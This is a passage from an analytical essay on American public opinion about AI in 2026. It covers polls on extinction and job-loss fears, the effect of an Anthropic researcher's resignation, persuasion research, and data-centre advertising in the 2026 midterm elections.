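Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey with the same title as the September one, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut the number of jobs. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults a similar question in May, and 65% expected fewer jobs, 18% more, and 17% no effect. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the results of a survey of 1,110 adults from the end of 2024, which asked respondents about both extinction and their own work.

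| Poll | Human survival | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| MarketingProfs | 36% concerned that AI will end the human race (late 2024) | 72% not concerned about losing their own job or hours (late 2024) |
| CBS News | Most worried about AI acting on its own to harm people (September 2026) | 65% expected fewer jobs (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival (September 2026) | 70% expected fewer jobs (March 2026) |

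The Quinnipiac figures are almost equal, but expecting something isn't the same as being concerned about it. A person may expect fewer jobs and look forward to early retirement, or think extinction unlikely and still be concerned about it. A fair comparison would require asking the same people how concerned they were about each danger, in the same week and on the same scale.

The MarketingProfs survey came closer to this. Even in 2024, 72% of respondents said they weren't concerned about their own jobs, so at most 28% were, and a larger share was concerned about the end of the human race. Some of the 72% must have been retired or out of work, but the pattern also appears among workers. In 2026, Gallup found that 27% of them worried that technology would make their job obsolete. Job loss draws more concern than extinction when the question is about the country's jobs, but often less when it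 is about "your job". Campaigners who choose job loss because it feels personal are therefore relying on the version that draws less concern.

In the 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were also concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% of people overall. We would expect the reverse if the fear came only from ignorance and old films. However, people are poor judges of how much they know, and those who read most about AI may have started reading because it worried them.

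### How much changed

To tell whether concern about extinction changed after the resignation, we need questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after it, and there are few of them. High figures from September alone don't show a change.

Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a negative or a positive impact on society. In September, 39% said negative, up from 36% in August, and 11% said positive. Reuters correctly called the 39% the highest level yet, but the series is only seven months old. Each poll also has a margin of error of about three points, so the rise since August could easily be due to chance.

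Answers to Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more good or more harm moved slightly the other way. In March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). After the hacks, the resignation, the call for a slowdown and three weeks of coverage, 53% expected more harm and 34% still expected more good.

Opinion had moved much more in the previous year. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. That period includes Amodei's forecast about office jobs and the first big layoffs that companies blamed on AI, but neither the hacks nor the resignation. Gallup's survey with Bentley University also found that the share who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. But that share had been 40% in 2023, so at least part of the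 recent shift against AI is a return to where opinion stood soon after ChatGPT's release.

These questions are not ideal for detecting a fear of extinction, because Quinnipiac asks about people's "day-to-day life" and Reuters/Ipsos asks about the impact AI is having now. Someone who decided in September that AI might kill them in 2034 could still say that it was useful to them today. The steady answers show that the resignation didn't turn people against AI in general, but fear of extinction may have risen sharply without changing those answers.

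YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI might bring the human race to an end. In November 2023, 18% of 1,989 adults were very concerned and 25% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 43% (YouGov, 2023). The survey from late 2024 used almost the same wording and found 36%, and in June 2025 YouGov again found 43%. Concern therefore hardly changed overall during about a year and a half that included a good deal of alarming news about AI.

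Concern then grew among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov published these figures at about the time Coxon resigned, so it may have done the interviews before the public had heard of him. If so, most of the rise among liberals had already happened. If not, to explain the rise, his posts would have had to worry liberals without affecting conservatives, which seems unlikely for a warning about human extinction.

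Party loyalty is a more plausible explanation. President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk, and voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already support. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found a similar shift on a different question. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while the national average had hardly changed. Large opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, which may be one reason the general questions look so steady.

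The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. Between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In *Politico*'s poll a few days earlier, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Extinction may not yet be a partisan issue, but the YouGov trend suggests it could become one.

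Evidence from after September is thinner. On 8 October Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held this view in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC. But most people already thought AI was moving too fast well before Coxon said so. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, 71% thought so, and a few weeks later majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said "too quickly". Because the two polls worded the question differently, the lower figure in the later one doesn't show that worry about the pace had fallen.

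Issue rankings don't show whether the attention outlasted the headlines either. About a third of Americans counted AI among their main voting issues in October, but that question is too different from Gallup's open-ended one, last reported for July, to show a rise. Gallup's autumn figures, or search data like those Trippenbach and colleagues collected for 2021 to 2025, would be a better check.

### Why speaking against one's own interest persuades

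In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students at Yale read articles on four subjects. The researchers kept each article's text the same but varied its supposed source. For example, a piece on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine came either from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. The share of readers who moved towards the article's position, minus the share who moved away, was 23% for trusted sources and about 7% for distrusted ones.

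Oppenheimer was better informed about atomic energy than *Pravda*, and to an American student he also seemed more honest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams looked at honesty more directly in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). They had people read an argument from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal about how much power prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power for prosecutors, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

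In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed that listeners ask why a speaker has taken a position. If his interests or his audience would explain it, they learn little from hearing it. If he says the opposite of what they expected, they look for another reason, and the obvious one is that the facts persuaded him. In the researchers' experiment, people read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. Those who believed he had given it to a pro-business audience thought him more sincere, and agreed with him more, than those who believed he had been speaking to environmentalists. American courts rely on similar reasoning when they admit second-hand evidence of a statement that went against the speaker's interests.

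Coxon fits this account well. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his stock options vested. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone who wanted attention but didn't believe his own warning could have waited until the options vested in November. Coxon also wrote that he was leaving the industry altogether, so he wasn't advertising himself to a competitor.

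What Coxon gave up is evidence that he was sincere, but people regularly make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be false. He could speak with authority about how fast the models were improving because he had helped to train them. He had no special knowledge of what governments would do or how a superintelligence would behave, and on those questions Hubinger's agreement adds more support than Coxon's lost options do. Hubinger's most credible statement may have been his admission that Anthropic lacked a plan, since an employee has strong reasons to keep that quiet.

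The company heads are a harder case, because people disagree about where their interests lie. Critics have argued for years that warnings of extinction are marketing. They reason that a product that might be powerful enough to end the world is presumably also powerful enough to be useful to businesses, which attracts investors. On this view, Amodei isn't speaking against his interest, and an audience that accepts it should give his warnings no extra credit. Coxon evidently expected this charge, since he wrote that his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

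In *Politico*'s poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings about AI, while 26% thought the leaders issued them to make their products seem more powerful or important. Respondents had to choose between the two, although a chief executive can believe a warning and also notice that it helps him raise money.

The public's reaction is some evidence against the marketing theory, at least as a description of what the warnings achieve. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and the same share thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries. These are poor results for a company hoping to impress its customers. In a subtler version of the theory, the leading companies benefit from regulation itself. Strict rules usually burden small competitors more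 than large ones, and a slowdown that all the leading companies agreed on would let each of them spend less on development without falling behind the others. Amodei's proposal is consistent with both sincere fear and this kind of self-interest.

Half the public believes the warnings, although few people trust those who give them. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. In May, 78% had told CBS News that AI companies wanted more power for themselves. The experiment with the criminal suggests that people can easily distrust a speaker and still believe his warning. People who think badly of a speaker expect him to say whatever suits him, so they notice when he says something that doesn't. An executive who promised that AI would cure cancer would not benefit from this, because distrustful listeners expect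 such promises from someone selling AI.

If this is right, low trust weakens the companies' reassurances more than their warnings, and it would also weaken their proposals. A voter could believe Amodei's warning that AI might kill everyone and still not want him to help write the rules. The public seemed to hold a similar view in September, when most people doubted that the companies could regulate themselves and many wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting standards.

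In the focus groups that Engagious held in July, however, conservatives were unmoved by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, even though all three were criticising their own industry. They may have seen the warnings as self-serving, or disliked the men too much to consider their motives. A survey experiment could test these explanations by showing people the same warning about extinction, attributed to either a serving chief executive, a researcher who had given up his stock options, or a university professor with nothing to gain. Researchers could also ask respondents whether they thought the speaker stood to profit. The September polls can't separate the explanations, because by then most people had heard warnings from a mixture of these sources.

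A credible speaker's advantage may not last long. When Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later, the trusted sources had become less persuasive and the distrusted ones more so, until there was no gap between them. The students seemed to remember the arguments better than where they had read them. Later experiments have produced this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions, for instance when the argument is strong and people learn after reading it that the source is unreliable. By the midterm elections on 3 November, Americans who were struck in September by what Coxon gave up might have forgotten his name, and some of the 26% who put the warnings down to marketing might have forgotten why they dismissed them.

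## What campaigns said about AI in the 2026 US elections

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, American campaigns spent well over $100 million on ads attacking data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, not job loss or extinction. The ads are good evidence of what campaign professionals, who had polls to consult and money at stake, thought would win votes. None of the analyses published in the two weeks after the election settles whether the ads did win votes.

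### Counting the ads

The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, looked for ads on what it calls "tech accountability". In *The AI Election* (2026), it counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which at least one side ran such ads, which cost roughly $60 million "by some estimates". It counts only two such ads by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024.

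The counts of two and 136 ads aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covers only ads that mentioned Big Tech, whereas for 2026 the group also searched for "data center", "surveillance", "online safety" and similar phrases. Even so, there must have been a large increase, since few candidates had any reason to mention data centres in 2022. In the same document, the group says it wants Democrats to keep using the message.

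Democrats ran these ads in 125 of the races and Republicans in 28, which means that both parties did so in 17.

Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, report a much higher estimate from AdImpact, a commercial firm that tracks political advertising. It estimates that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centres in the general election alone. Democrats spent $140 million of this and Republicans $28 million. Over half of the total went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. When the reporters asked AdImpact for an ad that made an openly positive case for data centres, the firm couldn't find one.

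Supporters of data centres did advertise online at first. *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (Lieb, 2026), a Pew analysis of 20,751 political ads, found that 42% of those mentioning data centres in January were in favour of them and 31% were against. By October, 3% were in favour, 57% were against, and the rest took no clear position. The share against had already reached 57% in April, so the main change after that was a fall in the share in favour. Local candidates also ran ads on the issue. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites an Absecon Group analysis that found more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centres by late September.

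These are large numbers for a subject that hardly existed in politics two years earlier, but they are a small part of the whole. Spending on political advertising passed $11 billion in late October, according to Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. AdImpact's $173 million is less than 2% of that. (It is also unrelated to the $187 million that campaigns spent promoting ads *made with* AI, a figure from Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.)

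### Electricity bills and favours for business

Tech Oversight says the two most common themes were that data centres and Big Tech make life more expensive and that technology companies have bought influence in Washington. It doesn't report how many ads used each theme, so we know roughly how the themes rank but not how far apart they are.

A group called Believe in Wisconsin spent $634,795 in August to air a typical ad about the cost of living, in support of David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor. The group promised that Crowley would lower costs, make housing affordable and "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket", presenting AI as one more reason why people are short of money. In Florida, supporters of the Republican candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, spent over $2.5 million on an ad with a very similar message, in which he vowed to protect families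 from "data centers that jack up utility rates".

Both ads come from NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), which used AdImpact's data for January to August. In those months, Republicans spent about $22 million and Democrats about $21 million. The similar totals don't show that the parties agree, because more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where much of the advertising attacked Burt Jones, who lost the Republican primary for governor. In the general election, Democrats outspent Republicans five to one.

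The ads about corruption were more personal. In Ohio, supporters of the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". They combined both themes by accusing him of giving corporations $2.5 billion in tax breaks and raising electricity bills by thousands of dollars. Husted had championed data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor and ran no ads on the subject. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), these ads portrayed Graham as the president's puppet, more interested in his data centres than in lowering people's living expenses. Graham had also received $4.5 million from the AI industry, which made the attack easier.

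Other themes appeared less often. Tech Oversight found candidates who promised to protect children online, called for a pause on data centres, connected AI with insurers' refusals to pay for health care, or warned of AI's dangers. It doesn't count these ads either, or specify in its summary which dangers the candidates meant.

### Why jobs and extinction were not the main themes

All these counts could have missed ads about jobs or extinction. Tech Oversight's search terms did not include "AI", "jobs" or "extinction", and AdImpact and Pew counted ads that mentioned data centres. None of the three would have recorded a candidate's ad warning that AI would replace nurses if it didn't mention Big Tech or data centres. The counts do show that, among ads that mentioned the industry, subjects other than jobs and extinction were more common.

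Campaigns had reasons to prefer those subjects. Voters get an electricity bill every month and can drive past a data centre, but most have not lost a job to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include electricity prices among the six themes they tested, so the ads don't contradict their ranking of jobs first.

Candidates for governor can also promise to act on data centres. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told NPR that the federal government has little to do with permits for new data centres and that governors were under pressure to slow construction. Races for governor accounted for about $32 million of the $45 million spent up to August.

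Candidates had less to offer on jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who feared what AI would do to the careers they had just started. But when an interviewer asked him what politicians should do for them, he answered, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet" (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This lack of policy answers may also help explain why party leaders had written so little about AI and automation before 2026.

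Supporters of data centres, including President Trump and many other Republicans, were already saying that the buildings would bring work to local communities. Opponents could reply that a finished data centre employs very few people. Participants in focus groups held by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan described "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". An argument about AI and jobs could therefore easily turn into one about construction workers and security guards rather than the office workers Amodei had warned about.

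How campaigns treated extinction is harder to explain, because by the autumn most voters opposed superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. Of those polled, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm conducted the poll at the end of September, and the results came out on 30 October. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks before the poll, so news of his warning may have raised the figures.

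A consultant who saw that poll could still sensibly have advised a candidate to talk about electricity bills. In Jain's poll that summer, most voters who thought extinction was likely did not include AI in their top two issues. Voters already understand a higher electricity bill, but a candidate who warns of superintelligence has thirty seconds to explain what it is and persuade them that a governor or a new member of Congress can do anything about it.

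It's debatable whether an ad about electricity bills is a warning about AI. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres, although he also considers the complaints about water and electricity reasonable. Some people in Buchanan's focus groups wondered whether data centres were for surveillance. Hearing that they also run GPS and Netflix did little to persuade participants, because those services already worked. Mamo heard a vaguer unease from voters, who felt "like the world was spinning faster" and out of their control. If Persily is right, some people who fear unemployment or worse may have voted against a data centre because it was the only part of AI on the ballot.

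### Ads paid for by the AI industry

Two networks funded largely by people or companies in the AI industry also advertised in the election, often without mentioning AI. Leading the Future opposes rules that it thinks would constrain innovation. It is a super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money for political ads if it works independently of candidates. It received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Its rival, Public First Action, wants more regulation and received $40 million from Anthropic.

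Koltai examined more than 300 of the online video campaigns that these networks paid for. An ad in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while one in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The money for both came from Leading the Future, which had given $20 million each to a group that targets Democrats and a group that targets Republicans. Groups that Public First Action funds also supported both parties in Texas, backing a Republican with a pro-Trump message and a Democrat with an anti-Trump one.

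Leading the Future may have avoided talking about AI because the industry knew it was unpopular, but that doesn't explain why its rival did the same, since most voters shared the rival's support for safety rules. Both networks may simply have wanted to elect people who would later vote their way, and chosen whatever message seemed most likely to help with each audience. Even so, the rival network, which exists to promote AI regulation, apparently didn't expect the subject to win these races despite majority support for its position.

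The networks also changed how they spent their money over the year. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to trace $50.7 million that they spent on the party primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had sponsored a state AI safety law. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

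Sledge's sources thought the networks had retreated after discovering how much the public disliked the industry. Rick Claypool, who studies corporate money in politics for the campaign group Public Citizen, said AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In a safe seat, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and influencing a few thousand primary voters takes less money than influencing a whole state. This helps explain why the networks preferred primaries, but it was as true in the spring as in the autumn, so it doesn't explain as well why they held back so much in October.

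The networks had some reason to hide their support. Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, reports a survey of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had taken money from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties to support someone who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres. The survey came from Guardrails Action, which campaigns against the industry, and it is easier to tell a pollster you would switch parties than to do it. The exit polls would have looked very different if a quarter of voters had switched parties over AI.

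### A late campaign in four districts

Five days before the election, a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together announced a $4 million campaign about AI policy itself. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) lists the four Republican targets: Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan. All four voted in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part of the bill.

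Tomorrow Together chose this attack because of polls it had commissioned in the four districts. In those polls, voters were more concerned about efforts to block state AI laws than about data centres, and trusted Democrats over Republicans by seven to ten points to hold AI executives accountable. If these polls were right, campaigns elsewhere may have spent too much of their money on messages about data centres. But the results could also be due to the questions, since a voter who has never heard of the 2025 bill may still object to it strongly when a pollster describes it.

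The campaign could not show how far worry about AI would affect votes, although Curi called it a test of that. Newsweek's list of defeated Republicans, published the day after the election, includes Van Orden and Bresnahan, but also eleven other House members whom Tomorrow Together had not targeted. Republicans lost seats across the country that year, so the two might have lost without the ads. To measure the ads' effect, the group would have had to choose districts, or neighbourhoods within a district, at random.

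### Whether AI changed any votes

Analysts disagreed about how much AI had mattered, partly because their polls asked different questions. After the election, Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1%. In an October NBC News poll, 3% called data centres the most important issue facing the country. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

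CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Voters could name several major factors, and those angry about prices may have counted data centres as part of that complaint. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument, citing voters' main objection to data centres, which was that they might raise electricity prices.

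The clearest results came from local ballots, where people voted directly on data centres. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centre projects. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. These votes are evidence of mobilisation, but most of the measures were in Ohio and Illinois, and a town is unlikely to hold such a vote unless somebody there is already upset.

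It is much harder to tell whether the same feeling helped any candidate. Mansoor (2026) points out in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* that the Democrats who won the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised to halt new data centres. About three quarters of voters in NBC's exit poll opposed having one in their community. But CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed one, and that they mostly voted Republican anyway. Voters were also tired of the president, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), and that alone could account for Democratic gains in places with and without data centres.

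Newsweek rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were boosters. To tell whether the rating was related to losing, we would have to compare them with Republicans who kept their seats in similarly close races. If the share of boosters in that group was also 87%, the rating had nothing to do with who lost.

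An analysis posted on X and cited by Reason suggests that the ads didn't help. Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that Democrats gained little by attacking data centres because Republicans had also turned against them. The difference may also come from where campaigns used the message. Tech Oversight found it in every toss-up race for governor and in 86% of toss-up Senate races, and candidates in close races tend to win by less than candidates in safe ones, regardless of their ads.

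None of these articles reports a randomised test of an ad about AI, and without one there is no good way to separate the ads' effect from that of everything else that happened that year. The effect was probably small. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political ads, most of them from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an ad changed the share of people who supported a candidate by less than one percentage point. An effect that small could decide a very close race, but no exit poll would detect it.

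Tech Oversight argues that the spending is evidence, because campaigns poll, test and vet a message before they put hundreds of thousands of dollars behind it. Some surely did. But operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* just before the election that messages against data centres were performing poorly with voters, so not all the private tests can have been as encouraging as Tech Oversight assumes. Campaigns also copy one another, answer attacks from the other side, and hire consultants who often earn a percentage of the ad spending. The spending figures can also overstate how much campaigns relied on the message, because NPR's total covers any ad that mentions data centres. Crowley's ad, for example, made three promises, and only one was about data centres.

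Consultants may not be very good judges of what persuades people. For *Political Practitioners Poorly Predict Which Messages Persuade the Public* (2024), David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tested 172 political messages on the public and asked political professionals to predict which would be most effective. The professionals did barely better than chance or than members of the public.

Their beliefs can still affect the law, because politicians share them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. In an August memo that NPR obtained, the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns warned the technology industry that politicians across the country would become wary of data centres if Husted lost in Ohio. He did lose,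 and senators may well remember that when they vote on the next AI bill, even without proof that data centres caused his defeat.
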